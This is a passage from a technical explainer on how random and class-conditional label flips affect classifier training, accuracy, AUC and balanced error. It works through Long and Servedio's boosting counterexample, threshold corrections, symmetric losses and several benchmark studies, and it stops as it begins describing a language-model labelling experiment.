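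The true label of all four cases is positive. Long and Servedio call the one at (1, 0) the large-margin example, the one at (γ, 5γ) the puller, and the two identical ones at (γ, −γ) the penalizers, where γ is a small positive number. Any classifier with a positive α₁ and α₂ = 0 classifies all four correctly.

Now flip labels at a rate of 0.1, set γ to 0.01 and find the weights with the lowest average logistic loss. They are about α₁ = 2.3 and α₂ = 18.8, with these results:

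| Case | Features | Score | Predicted probability of positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | (1, 0) | 2.32 | 0.91 |
| Puller | (0.01, 0.05) | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Penalizers (two) | (0.01, −0.01) | −0.16 | 0.46 |

Both penalizers fall below the threshold, so accuracy on the clean labels is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

One in ten of the large-margin example's labels is wrong, and the loss on those labels grows with the example's score, so the best α₁ is only about 2.3. If α₂ were zero, the other three cases would have scores of about 0.02, barely on the right side of the threshold. Raising α₂ lifts the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's, so the average loss falls from 0.594 to 0.568, but the classifier then misclassifies both penalizers.

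Choosing the classifier with the fewest mistakes would have avoided the problem, because the classifier with α₂ = 0 disagrees with 10% of the training labels after flipping, while the one produced by training disagrees with 50%.

For any flip rate between zero and one half, and any loss in a broad family that includes the logistic loss and the one behind AdaBoost, a well-known boosting method, some value of γ produces the same failure. Neither stopping training early nor limiting the total weight prevents it. But the data are built to cause this failure, with γ chosen to suit the loss and the flip rate.

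The failure also requires a rigid model. If training could set each case's score separately, all four would get a score of about 2.2 (a probability of 0.9) and be classified correctly. Long and Servedio note that their result therefore doesn't contradict earlier proofs that boosting finds the best classifier given enough data, because those proofs assume that the model can match any pattern of scores. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) followed this up in *What killed the Convex Booster?* with a boosting method that can build several kinds of model using the same kinds of loss. It fails on Long and Servedio's data when it builds a linear model, but finds the best classifier at any flip rate below one half when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

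A less extreme version of the problem appears in ordinary samples. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) tests a related problem from Long and Servedio, with 21 features that are each +1 or −1. The sign of their sum always gives the right class. With 10% of the 800 training labels flipped, AdaBoost got 28.2% of the clean labels wrong and LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, got 26.6% wrong. RobustBoost got 11.0% wrong, and the paper's own method, which uses a non-convex loss, got 9.8% wrong.

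So a large drop in a linear model's accuracy in a flipping test doesn't prove that the labels have lost their information. Training a more flexible model on the same flipped labels, with enough data to keep it from memorizing them, can show whether the linear model was the problem.

### When one class flips more than the other

Suppose that doctors miss 30% of the patients who have a disease but never diagnose it in a healthy person. In the notation for class-conditional noise, ρ+ is 0.3 and ρ− is 0. The class probability in the noisy labels is now

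η′ = (1 − ρ+)η + ρ−(1 − η),

which in this case is simply 0.7η. A patient with a true class probability of 0.5 has a noisy one of 0.35, so the right threshold on the noisy labels is 0.35 rather than 0.50. Menon and colleagues give the general formula for this threshold, (1 − ρ+ + ρ−)/2.

A classifier that keeps its threshold at 0.50 marks a case positive only if η is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. It gets the wrong answer for every kind of case with η between 0.50 and 0.71. The table shows the effect on five equal-sized groups of patients.

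| True class probability η | Noisy class probability η′ | Marked at threshold 0.50 | Marked at threshold 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | negative | negative |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | negative | negative |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | negative | positive |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | negative | positive |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | positive | positive |

With the threshold at 0.35, the classifier's accuracy is 76%, the best possible for these groups. At 0.50 it is 64%. AUC is the same in both cases because the order of the groups doesn't change, so it wouldn't reveal the 12-point loss. More data wouldn't help, because the model has learned the noisy probabilities perfectly.

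The threshold depends only on the difference between the two flip rates. With ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.2 it is 0.45, and with equal rates it is 0.50, however high they are. In a flipping test, the researcher has chosen the rates and can correct the threshold directly. With real errors, the rates have to be estimated. Menon and colleagues show that they can be estimated from the noisy probabilities if some cases are almost certainly positive and others almost certainly negative. By the formula above, η′ then ranges from ρ− to 1 − ρ+, or about 0.2 to 0.7 in this example.

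Feature-dependent noise can do even more damage, because flips concentrated on one kind of case can push its class probability across one half even when the overall flip rate is low.

### Why a few flips can help

A model sometimes does slightly better on clean data after a few of its training labels are flipped. This can be chance, but the flips can also cause the improvement. *Binary classification with corrupted labels* (Lee and Barber, 2022) starts from the fact that flipping each label with probability ρ is the same as replacing it with a fair coin toss with probability 2ρ, because the toss gives back the original label half the time.

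For a given model, the average training loss after random flips therefore works out, in expectation, as

(1 − 2ρ)(L + λR), with λ = 2ρ/(1 − 2ρ),

where L is the average loss on the original labels and R is the expected loss if every label were a coin toss. Flipping labels thus has the same effect, on average, as adding a penalty R with strength λ. At ρ = 0.1, λ is 0.25.

The penalty R grows as the score moves away from zero in either direction. With the logistic loss, R is 0.69 at a score of 0, 1.13 at 2 and 2.51 at 5. It discourages extreme confidence, much as the usual penalty on large weights does. Engineers add such penalties deliberately, a practice called regularization, to stop models from fitting chance patterns in a small training set.

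The effect is greatest when a linear model can separate the training classes perfectly. Logistic regression then has no best solution, because doubling all the weights of a separating model always lowers the loss. With a few wrong labels, very large weights raise the loss, so training can settle on finite weights.

Lee and Barber proved how far this can go for linear models. Up to a constant factor, the test loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most

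√ρ + √(d ln n / n)/√ρ,

where d is the number of features and n the number of training examples. The first part grows with the flip rate, because the penalty distorts the model. The second part shrinks, because the penalty steadies it. The total is smallest when ρ is proportional to √(d ln n / n), so the helpful share of flips shrinks as the data grow. With 50 features, going from 400 to 2,000 examples halves it.

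They then simulated those two sample sizes, with 50 features and flip rates from 0 to 0.2. A small share of flips reduced the test loss substantially at 400 examples but made no noticeable difference at 2,000. Both the proof and the simulation used a smooth training loss, and Lee and Barber leave open how the flips affect the error rate, so a gain in accuracy is plausible but not guaranteed. Their result also doesn't cover models without weights to shrink, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Other researchers are studying a similar effect in neural networks. For example, *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) examines label noise during training when the useful signal in the data is weak.

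If accuracy rises at a flip rate of 0.02 or 0.05, the most likely explanations are chance and a baseline model with too little regularization. Tuning the regularization penalty on the clean labels first makes the comparison fairer and will often remove the gain.

### What happens when the test labels flip too

So far the test labels have been clean. If they flip at the same rate, Angluin and Laird's formula, written for accuracy instead of error, gives the score that a classifier with a true accuracy of A appears to have:

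measured accuracy = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)A.

A classifier with a true accuracy of 0.95 appears to have 0.86 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.68 at ρ = 0.3.

| True accuracy | Measured at ρ = 0.1 | Measured at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Accuracy measured on flipped test labels falls steeply as ρ rises, even for a classifier that the flips did not harm. Flipped test labels also make memorization look more harmful than it is. A model that copies its training labels has a true accuracy of 1 − ρ, but its measured accuracy is 1 − 2ρ + 2ρ². At ρ = 0.1, it gets 90% of cases right, but its measured accuracy is 82%.

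If the flip rate ρ is known, true accuracy is (measured accuracy − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ), so a measured accuracy of 0.86 at ρ = 0.1 corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.95. This corrected estimate is less precise: with 1,000 test cases, its standard error is about 0.014, compared with about 0.007 when the labels are clean. Matching the precision of the clean test would take about four times as many cases.

The correction also assumes that label errors are independent of the classifier's mistakes. That is true of random flips but often not of human errors. A model trained on one team's labels may repeat that team's habitual mistakes, and if the same team labelled the test set, those mistakes are counted as correct. The model's measured accuracy can then be higher than its true accuracy, and the formula would raise the estimate even further above the true value.

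## What random flips do to AUC

When the test labels are flipped, a model's measured accuracy is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)A, whatever the class balance. AUC has a similar formula, but its slope depends on the class balance. In the example of 1,000 cases with 50 positives and a flip rate of 0.1, a model with a true AUC of 0.90 scores only 0.626 against the flipped labels. If half the cases were positive, it would score 0.82. The model is equally good either way, and its lower scores come from the flipped test labels. The AUC of a model trained on flipped labels falls for a different reason.

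### Measuring AUC against flipped labels

Menon and colleagues gave the formula in terms of the contamination rates α and β, the shares of wrong labels among the cases labelled positive and negative:

AUC on flipped labels = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

*Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the shortest proof, which sorts pairs of cases by their true classes. AUC on flipped labels compares every case labelled positive with every case labelled negative. The example has 140 cases labelled positive and 860 labelled negative, which makes 120,400 pairs.

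| True class of the case labelled positive | True class of the case labelled negative | Pairs | Chance that the case labelled positive scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 38,475 | 0.90 |
| positive | positive | 225 | 0.50 |
| negative | negative | 81,225 | 0.50 |
| negative | positive | 475 | 0.10 |

When both cases in a pair belong to the same class, the one labelled positive has a 0.50 chance of scoring higher, because the flips picked cases without regard to their features. The average chance over all pairs is 0.626. Two-thirds of the pairs compare two negatives, which brings the average closer to 0.50.

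For the general formula, replace the counts with the shares (1 − α)(1 − β), (1 − α)β, α(1 − β) and αβ, multiply each by its chance and add. The result is easier to read as a distance from one half:

AUC on flipped labels − ½ = (1 − α − β)(true AUC − ½).

With balanced classes, α and β are both 0.1, so the distance is multiplied by 0.8, as it is for accuracy. With 5% positives, it is multiplied by 0.316. Xie and colleagues' formula needs contamination rates, although at one point they describe their rates as the chance that a case is mislabelled, which sounds like a flip rate. Using 0.1 for both rates would give 0.82 at any class balance.

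If the contamination rates are known, the formula can be inverted to recover the clean AUC, 0.5 + (0.626 − 0.5)/0.316 = 0.90. By a standard approximation, though, the corrected AUC from 1,000 test cases has a standard error of about 0.085, against 0.029 with clean labels. Matching the clean test's precision would take roughly eight times as many cases.

Much of this damage comes from flipping both classes at the same rate. Ushio and colleagues analyze a scheme that instead replaces a share ν of the labels with random ones, and the researcher chooses how often the random labels are positive. If they are positive as often as the real ones, the share of positives stays the same and the factor is exactly 1 − ν. Replacing 20% of the labels in the example this way would mislabel about 19 cases instead of 100, and the true AUC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.82. A tester who wants the same amount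 of ranking noise in datasets with different class balances could use this scheme instead of symmetric flips.

### The order of the models survives

If α + β is below 1, a model with a higher true AUC also has a higher expected AUC on flipped labels. In the example, models with true AUCs of 0.90 and 0.88 would have expected AUCs of 0.626 and 0.620. The gap shrinks from 0.02 to 0.006, so chance can easily hide it in a small test set.

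This also holds for class-conditional noise, because the proof doesn't require the two classes to flip at the same rate. The class probability in the noisy labels still rises whenever η rises, so sorting cases by that probability gives the same order as sorting them by η, which is the best possible ranking.

Symmetric noise also preserves the ranking of models by accuracy, and *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) uses this to choose between models on noisy labels. The ranking can change when labels in one class are flipped more often than those in the other. Suppose that half the cases are positive, 30% of the positives are labelled negative, and all the negatives are labelled correctly. Two models then compare as follows.

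| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 24% |
| Error rate on clean labels | 10% | 13% |
| Error rate on flipped labels | 22% | 20.8% |
| Balanced error on flipped labels | 19.2% | 21.5% |

Someone who chose by accuracy on the flipped labels would pick Model 2, which is worse. Model 2 scores higher on those labels because both it and the labels miss diagnoses. Using balanced error instead, they would pick Model 1.

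Feature-dependent noise can also lower AUC. For example, if two groups of patients have positive-class probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, and labels flip at a rate of 0.3 in the first group and never in the second, the noisy probabilities are 0.54 and 0.55. A model that learned them perfectly would rank the groups in the wrong order. It would lose no accuracy, because both probabilities are still above one half.

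### Why balanced error shares the formula and other measures don't

Balanced error follows the same rule as AUC:

balanced error on flipped labels = (1 − α − β) × true balanced error + (α + β)/2.

The proof starts with the cases labelled negative. A share β of them are really positive, and the classifier marks those positive at its true positive rate, 1 − FNR. The false positive rate on flipped labels is therefore (1 − β)FPR + β(1 − FNR), where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates on correct labels. In the same way, the false negative rate on flipped labels is (1 − α)FNR + α(1 − FPR). The two rates add up to (1 − α − β)(FPR + FNR) + α + β, and halving that sum gives the rule.

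Menon and colleagues derive the AUC formula from the one for balanced error. AUC equals 3/2 minus twice the balanced error averaged over thresholds set at the scores of the positive cases. Random flips move the balanced error at every threshold towards one half by the same factor, so they also move AUC towards one half by that factor.

The cancellation works only because the two error rates have equal weights. Suppose a hospital counts a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative and minimizes 2 × FPR + FNR. If α is 0.3 and β is 0, this sum measured on flipped labels equals 1.7 × FPR + 0.7 × FNR plus a constant, where FPR and FNR are the rates on clean labels. A false positive then counts about 2.4 times as much as a false negative, so the classifier with the lowest sum on flipped labels may not have the lowest sum on clean labels. Menon and colleagues prove that equal weights are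 the only ones that flips preserve for every α and β.

The classifier with the lowest balanced error marks a case positive if its class probability is above π, the overall share of positives. A case exactly at that threshold has features that are equally common among positives and negatives. Random flips mix some of each class into the other, which leaves those features equally common in both groups. The case is therefore exactly at the new threshold, the share of positive labels after flipping. At any other threshold, a case's features are more common in one class, and mixing changes how much more common they are.

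In the earlier example, doctors miss 30% of patients with a disease. The true class probabilities of the five groups of patients average 0.52, and after the missed diagnoses 36.4% of the labels are positive. A threshold of 0.364 on the noisy probabilities marks the same three groups positive as a threshold of 0.52 on the true ones. Anyone can find 0.364 by counting labels, but calculating the best threshold for accuracy, 0.35, required knowing the flip rates.

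Menon and colleagues prove that balanced error is the only threshold measure with this property for arbitrary contamination. AUC avoids the problem because it has no threshold. Other measures also qualify when the noise is more limited. Under symmetric noise, accuracy and some less familiar measures have thresholds that don't depend on the flip rate. If positives can lose their labels but negatives never do, a classifier can maximize the product of precision (the share of cases marked positive that are truly positive) and the true positive rate without knowing how many labels are missing.

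### Why a model trained on flipped labels still loses AUC

A label-flipping test keeps its test labels clean, so it should not show the drop from 0.90 to 0.626. The formulas above imply that clean AUC wouldn't fall at all with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. In practice it does fall, and in Menon and colleagues' experiments it fell much further on small datasets than on large ones.

The formula itself explains why sample size matters. Call a model's shortfall the difference between its AUC and the best possible one. Menon and colleagues show that

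shortfall on clean labels = shortfall on flipped labels / (1 − α − β).

A training set of limited size never determines the best ranking exactly. Suppose the flip rate is 0.1 and a model's AUC on the flipped distribution is 0.01 below the best possible. Its AUC on clean data is then 0.0125 below the best possible if the classes are balanced, and 0.032 below with 5% positives.

The size of the training set also enters the guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove. Their limit on the clean shortfall is proportional to

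(1/(1 − α − β)) × √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of cases labelled positive and negative. Flipping the labels makes the square root smaller in the example, because there are now 140 cases labelled positive rather than 50. The whole limit is therefore about twice what it would be without flips, not 3.2 times. With balanced classes, the group sizes don't change and the limit rises by a quarter. These are upper limits, and a particular model may lose much less.

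### Pairs that accuracy ignores

The limits don't show which cases a model gets wrong. Suppose a model has to learn which of two groups of patients is more likely to have a disease by comparing the share of positive labels in each. The table shows how many labelled patients it needs from each group for the expected difference between those shares to reach two standard errors.

| True class probabilities | After flips at ρ = 0.1 | Patients per group, clean labels | Patients per group, flipped labels | Increase |
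|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.46 and 0.54 | 198 | 311 | 1.6 times |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.14 and 0.18 | 220 | 670 | 3.0 times |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.108 and 0.116 | 1,180 | 12,430 | 10.5 times |

Flipping one label in ten shrinks every gap to 0.8 times its size, and detecting the smaller gap takes 1.56 times as many examples. That accounts for nearly all of the increase for rates of 0.45 and 0.55. The flips also add random variation. This matters little when about half the labels are positive, because those labels already vary almost as much as they can. But in a group where only 5% of patients are ill, the clean labels are nearly all the same, and the flips make them far more variable.

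With 220 patients in each group, the model would put 0.05 and 0.10 in the wrong order about 2% of the time with clean labels and about 13% of the time with flipped labels.

That mistake doesn't affect accuracy. Both groups have probabilities far below one half, so the best classifier marks both negative. The noisy probabilities of 0.14 and 0.18 are also far below one half, so a couple of dozen similar patients are enough to classify both groups correctly. Accuracy does depend on the order of 0.45 and 0.55, because the threshold lies between them, but flips affect that pair least.

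AUC measures how often a classifier ranks an ill patient above a healthy one. If one patient has a 0.10 probability of being ill and another has 0.05, the chance that the first is ill and the second healthy is 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. Ranking the second patient above the first loses the difference, 0.05, which equals the gap between the two patients' probabilities of being ill. Ushio and colleagues write the best possible AUC as an average over such pairs, and it does not depend on whether either probability is above or below one half.

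If these two groups each make up half of the population, ranking them correctly gives an AUC of 0.59 and ranking them wrongly gives 0.41. With either ranking, a classifier that marks everyone negative has an accuracy of 92.5%.

Real models pool information across similar cases instead of estimating each group separately, so they need fewer examples than the table suggests. But flips still do the most damage to comparisons among cases that are unlikely to be positive, and most cases in an imbalanced dataset are unlikely to be positive. In a flipping test on such data, accuracy can therefore hold steady while AUC falls.

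### Losses that cancel the flips

The loss function can also cause part of the fall in AUC. Counting wrongly ordered pairs gives a training algorithm as little guidance as counting mistakes, so a program that trains for AUC replaces the count with a smooth loss ℓ(z), where z is the score of the case labelled positive minus the score of the case labelled negative.

The proof with four kinds of pair uses the fact that if a pair is in the right order, the reversed pair is in the wrong order, so the two counts always add up to 1. Smooth losses usually don't have a constant sum like this. A loss that does, so that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K for some constant K, is called symmetric. (Symmetric noise is a separate idea.) The logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is not symmetric, because the sum is 1.39 at z = 0, 2.25 at z = 2 and 5.01 at z = 5. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᶻ), is symmetric, with a sum of 1 at every z.

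Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019) showed in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* that the average loss on flipped labels is (1 − α − β) times the average loss on clean ones, plus an extra term built from the sums ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z). With a symmetric loss, the extra term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. With the logistic loss, it grows as scores spread out, which pushes training toward giving cases similar scores.

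In the 1,000-case example, this extra term can outweigh the real objective. The loss on true positive-negative pairs has a weight of 0.316, and the extra term for pairs of negatives alone has a weight of 0.337. With balanced classes, the weights are 0.8 and 0.045.

Given enough data and a model that can produce any pattern of scores, minimizing the logistic loss on flipped labels still ranks cases by their class probabilities. The distortion matters when the model is too rigid to satisfy both parts of the objective. In Long and Servedio's four-case dataset, for example, a linear model trained with the logistic loss misclassified half the cases.

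A model trained with the unhinged loss, ℓ(z) = 1 − z, classifies every case in that dataset correctly. The loss is symmetric, and random flips only multiply its average score term by 1 − 2ρ. If the overall size of the weights is capped, the weights that minimize the loss are in the ratio 1.03 to 0.03 at any flip rate ρ below one half, and they give all four cases positive scores.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested the idea on small neural networks with one hidden layer, each trained on 500 cases labelled positive and 500 labelled negative. In the noisiest setting, α was 0.35 and β was 0.45, so 1 − α − β was 0.2, the same value that a flip rate of 0.4 gives with balanced classes. The table gives the average AUC on clean test data over 20 runs.

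| Dataset | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Barrier hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 0.909 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.792 | 0.736 |
| Waveform | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.823 | 0.751 |
| Twonorm | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.991 | 0.883 | 0.773 |
| Mushroom | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.890 | 0.778 |

The unhinged and sigmoid losses are symmetric. The barrier hinge loss, which the paper introduced, is symmetric within a set range of scores and has a steep penalty outside it. With flipped labels, all three beat the logistic loss by 7 to 12 points on every dataset, while on clean labels the losses performed about equally. The savage loss, which is not symmetric but has an upper limit on its penalty, reached only 0.801 on Spambase and 0.827 on Twonorm, so limiting the penalty was not enough.

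These networks had 500 hidden units and only 1,000 training examples, so they could memorize many wrong labels. Symmetric losses may have helped partly by slowing this memorization, and the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the distortion in the formula.

The results were less clear for the larger convolutional networks that Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained on images. The unhinged loss did very badly on balanced error, possibly because it has no lower limit, so a network can keep reducing it by making its scores larger. With the sigmoid loss, AUC on photographs of aeroplanes and horses fell as training went on, though more slowly than with the ordinary losses. The barrier hinge loss performed better.

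Symmetric losses have two general drawbacks. A symmetric loss that never goes below zero can't be convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate low points where training can get stuck), so it is harder to minimize. And when a symmetric loss is applied to one case at a time, the score that minimizes it shows only whether η is above or below one half. The class probability can't be recovered from that score, which rules out uses such as sending uncertain cases to a person.

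Researchers have since used symmetric losses to train classifiers without hand-labelled data. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) describes a way to train a document classifier from a list of relevant keywords. A program first splits the documents into two groups by how closely they match the keywords, which produces many wrong labels. A model then learns to rank the documents with a symmetric loss, and a final step chooses the classification threshold. The method works in principle whenever the closer-matching group contains a larger share of relevant documents than the other group, although it needs more data if the two shares are close.

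The condition also extends to more than two classes, where the losses for all the possible labels of a case must add up to a constant, as *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) explains. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) covers data where only some positives have labels, and there a symmetric loss again makes an unwanted term constant. The paper also gives a version for other losses, which must estimate that term from the labelled positives.

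## How far accuracy and AUC move in benchmark experiments

Few label-flipping tests report both accuracy and AUC for the same models. The largest that does is the random-noise part of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, which covers 22 models and 15 datasets. Most other recent tests report only one of the two measures, so they can't be used to compare them.

### Twenty-two models on fifteen datasets

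Each dataset is a table of records with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will return to hospital. The smallest has 2,220 credit records and the largest has 4 million records on public health coverage. Jackson and colleagues trained the models at flip rates from 0 to 50%. The table shows scores for eight of the models, in percent, averaged over datasets. Scores for noisy labels are also averaged over flip rates of 30% and 40%.

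| Model | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 30–40% flips | Change | AUC, no flips | AUC, 30–40% flips | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT | 85.35 | 84.26 | −1.09 | 82.96 | 78.97 | −3.99 |
| CatBoost | 85.06 | 83.61 | −1.45 | 83.95 | 78.77 | −5.18 |
| FT Transformer | 85.05 | 84.01 | −1.04 | 82.44 | 80.98 | −1.46 |
| ResNet | 83.77 | 81.98 | −1.79 | 80.95 | 76.93 | −4.02 |
| SVM | 83.43 | 78.11 | −5.32 | 78.26 | 71.83 | −6.43 |
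| MLP | 83.24 | 82.16 | −1.08 | 78.16 | 73.94 | −4.22 |
| Group DRO | 82.02 | 78.31 | −3.71 | 78.49 | 70.62 | −7.87 |
| MixUp | 77.11 | 73.51 | −3.60 | 77.13 | 72.74 | −4.39 |

CatBoost and Robust-GBDT are boosting methods that add up many small decision trees, and Robust-GBDT uses a loss designed for noisy labels. The MLP and ResNet are fairly plain neural networks. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss, and MixUp trains on blends of pairs of examples. The averages for Group DRO and MixUp cover only nine datasets, and those for FT Transformer cover 13.

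AUC fell further than accuracy for all eight models. The AUC loss was largest relative to the accuracy loss at lower flip rates: at 10–20%, CatBoost lost 0.18 points of accuracy and 2.03 points of AUC. At 30–40%, its error rate was about a tenth higher than without flips, rising from 14.9% to 16.4%, while the share of positive-negative pairs it put in the wrong order rose by about a third, from 16.1% to 21.2%.

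Accuracy also has less room to fall than AUC. A classifier that always chose the more common class would average between 76% and 79% accuracy on these 15 datasets, depending on how one reads the published class ratios. CatBoost trained on clean labels is only 6 to 9 points above that, and the flips removed between a sixth and a quarter of this margin. Its AUC with clean labels is 34 points above the 50 that random scoring would get, and the flips removed about 15% of that margin. As a share of the margin lost, accuracy held up no better than AUC.

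The SVM is the extreme case. At 30–40% flips, its accuracy is 78.1%, about what always choosing the common class would achieve. But its AUC of 71.8 is still far above chance, so it kept much of its ability to rank cases, and a better threshold might have recovered some of the accuracy.

### Whether the loss is significant

Jackson and colleagues conclude that leading models are robust to random label flips at rates of up to 40%, "with no significant degradation". The statistical test behind this conclusion compared accuracies. They describe no such test for AUC, which fell by 4 to 5 points for CatBoost and Robust-GBDT, two of the models they single out as robust.

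The test was also weak. It was a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the average accuracy at each flip rate with the spread of accuracies around it, without matching each dataset's noisy result to its clean result. The datasets vary widely, since always choosing the most common class gets under 60% on some of them and nearly 99% on sepsis. The most common class's share has a standard deviation of about 14 points across datasets. With that much spread and 15 datasets at each rate, average accuracy would have to drop by roughly 11 points to be significant in an unmatched comparison. The test found differences of up to 5.9 points insignificant.

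The unmatched test found significant damage only at a flip rate of 50%. Until someone runs a matched test, the results at lower rates mean only that the drop in accuracy was small compared with the differences between datasets, not that there was no drop. A matched test would look at the change within each dataset and could detect much smaller losses in accuracy or AUC.

### Where the ranking of the models changes

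On clean data, Robust-GBDT has the highest accuracy of the eight models and CatBoost has the highest AUC, one point above Robust-GBDT's. When 30–40% of training labels are flipped, CatBoost's AUC is 0.2 points below Robust-GBDT's. The better of the two by AUC therefore depends on the noise level, but Robust-GBDT has the higher accuracy in both cases.

Of the two neural networks, the MLP was slightly more accurate than ResNet with 30–40% of labels flipped (82.16% against 81.98%), but ResNet's AUC was 3 points higher. The MLP's accuracy fell by only 1.08 points, the smallest loss among the five models that ran on all 15 datasets, while its AUC fell by more than ResNet's or Robust-GBDT's.

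The accuracy and AUC results conflict most when comparing Group DRO with MixUp. With 30–40% of labels flipped, Group DRO is 4.8 points ahead on accuracy, but MixUp is 2.1 points ahead on AUC. Both averages leave out six datasets for the same reason, so the comparison is fair.

FT Transformer appears to have lost by far the least AUC, but its results leave out the two datasets with the most features. Other models lost more AUC on wide datasets than on narrower ones, so the omission may make FT Transformer look more robust than it is.

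Robust-GBDT trained with 30–40% of its labels flipped still beats the SVM trained on clean labels, by 0.8 points of accuracy and 0.7 points of AUC. On these datasets, choosing a better model mattered more than correcting all the flipped labels.

### Which datasets suffer most

Jackson and colleagues also correlated the change in each model's scores, from no flips to 30% flips, with characteristics of the datasets. A negative correlation means that the scores fell further on datasets with more of the characteristic. The table rounds the correlations to two decimals, and † marks those significant at the 5% level.

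| Model and measure | Class balance | Number of rows | Number of columns | Columns per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, accuracy | −0.44 | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| ResNet, AUC | 0.45 | 0.30 | −0.62† | −0.66† |
| CatBoost, accuracy | −0.41 | 0.27 | −0.75† | −0.68† |
| CatBoost, AUC | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.50 | −0.52† |
| SVM, accuracy | 0.28 | 0.01 | −0.54† | −0.57† |
| SVM, AUC | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.49 | −0.52† |
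| FT Transformer, accuracy | −0.45 | 0.09 | −0.73† | 0.05 |
| FT Transformer, AUC | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

With 15 datasets, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 in absolute value to be significant, and with FT Transformer's 13 it must exceed 0.55. Only the number of columns and the ratio of columns to rows reach these thresholds. Counting a fifth characteristic, how easily the classes separate, nine of the 40 correlations are significant. Chance alone would produce about two, so the finding that wide datasets are more fragile is probably not due to chance alone.

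ResNet's AUC fell further on datasets with many columns but its accuracy did not, while FT Transformer's accuracy fell further on those datasets but its AUC did not.

None of the correlations with class balance is significant, though their pattern fits the theory. AUC held up better on balanced datasets for all four models. Accuracy held up worse on them for three of the four, as expected if accuracy has little room to fall when one class is rare. But the evidence is thin. For ResNet's AUC, the measured correlation is 0.45, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.78. Jackson and colleagues advise caution with both wide and imbalanced datasets, but their correlations support the warning about wide datasets much better than the one about imbalance.

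Performance mostly fell less on larger datasets, as the theory predicts, but the correlations are weak. The benchmark has few datasets of each kind, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences between the datasets.

### Best runs and average runs

The table of models shows the score from each model's best run. This favours models that depend on careful tuning, such as FT Transformer, whose accuracy fell much further with average settings than with the best ones. The boosting models degraded very little with average settings too, so someone who can't run a long search for good settings has more reason to trust them.

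Jackson and colleagues also tuned the models unevenly, taking the settings for most from an earlier benchmark but searching for Robust-GBDT's themselves. Robust-GBDT leads CatBoost by 0.65 points in accuracy at 30–40% flips, and a difference in tuning could account for some of that. They compare best and average runs only on accuracy, so it isn't clear whether poor tuning lowers AUC as much.

### A malware test without AUC

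Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, flipped between 10% and 100% of the training labels in each of seven families of Windows malware. They compared ten models on accuracy, precision and recall (the true positive rate), but not AUC. They call the flips an attack but chose them at random.

The SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were flipped, and it collapsed only after 70%. The MLP did slightly better. Random Forest, which combines many decision trees, was more accurate than the SVM on clean labels, but its accuracy fell almost linearly as more labels were flipped. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used boosting programs, declined similarly, while an older style of boosting held up nearly as well as the MLP.

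The number of classes explains much of the difference between the SVM that tolerates 60% wrong labels and the apparently far less robust one in the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other six families, the correct label remains the most common until 86% are wrong, compared with 50% for two classes. A collapse somewhere after 70% is about what one would expect from a model with limited data.

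Accuracy could also have hidden a failure to recognise the smaller families. The three largest families make up 7,801 of the 8,054 samples, or 96.9%, so a model that never recognised any of the other four could score nearly 97%. Three of the ten models scored about 96% on clean labels. Precision and recall, averaged over the families, reveal such a failure only if every family counts equally in the average.

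In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) trained classifiers on skin images in eight classes, the largest of which had 54 times as many images as the smallest. Under class-conditional noise, one training method meant to resist label errors had an overall accuracy of 68% but missed every case in three of the rarer classes.

Bhargava and Stamp's results also can't show whether the failing models' scores still ranked the samples well. An analyst who checks the most suspicious files first needs a good ranking more than a good threshold. Random Forest's steady decline might be a loss of ranking ability, or the correct family may often have scored just below the top one, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two.

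### Language models

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a language model that reads a message and picks one of several listed options, such as the department that should handle it. They fine-tuned the model (trained an existing model further) on 2,818 examples written by another language model. For comparison, they trained a much simpler classifier, which used only counts of words and short character strings, on the same flipped labels.

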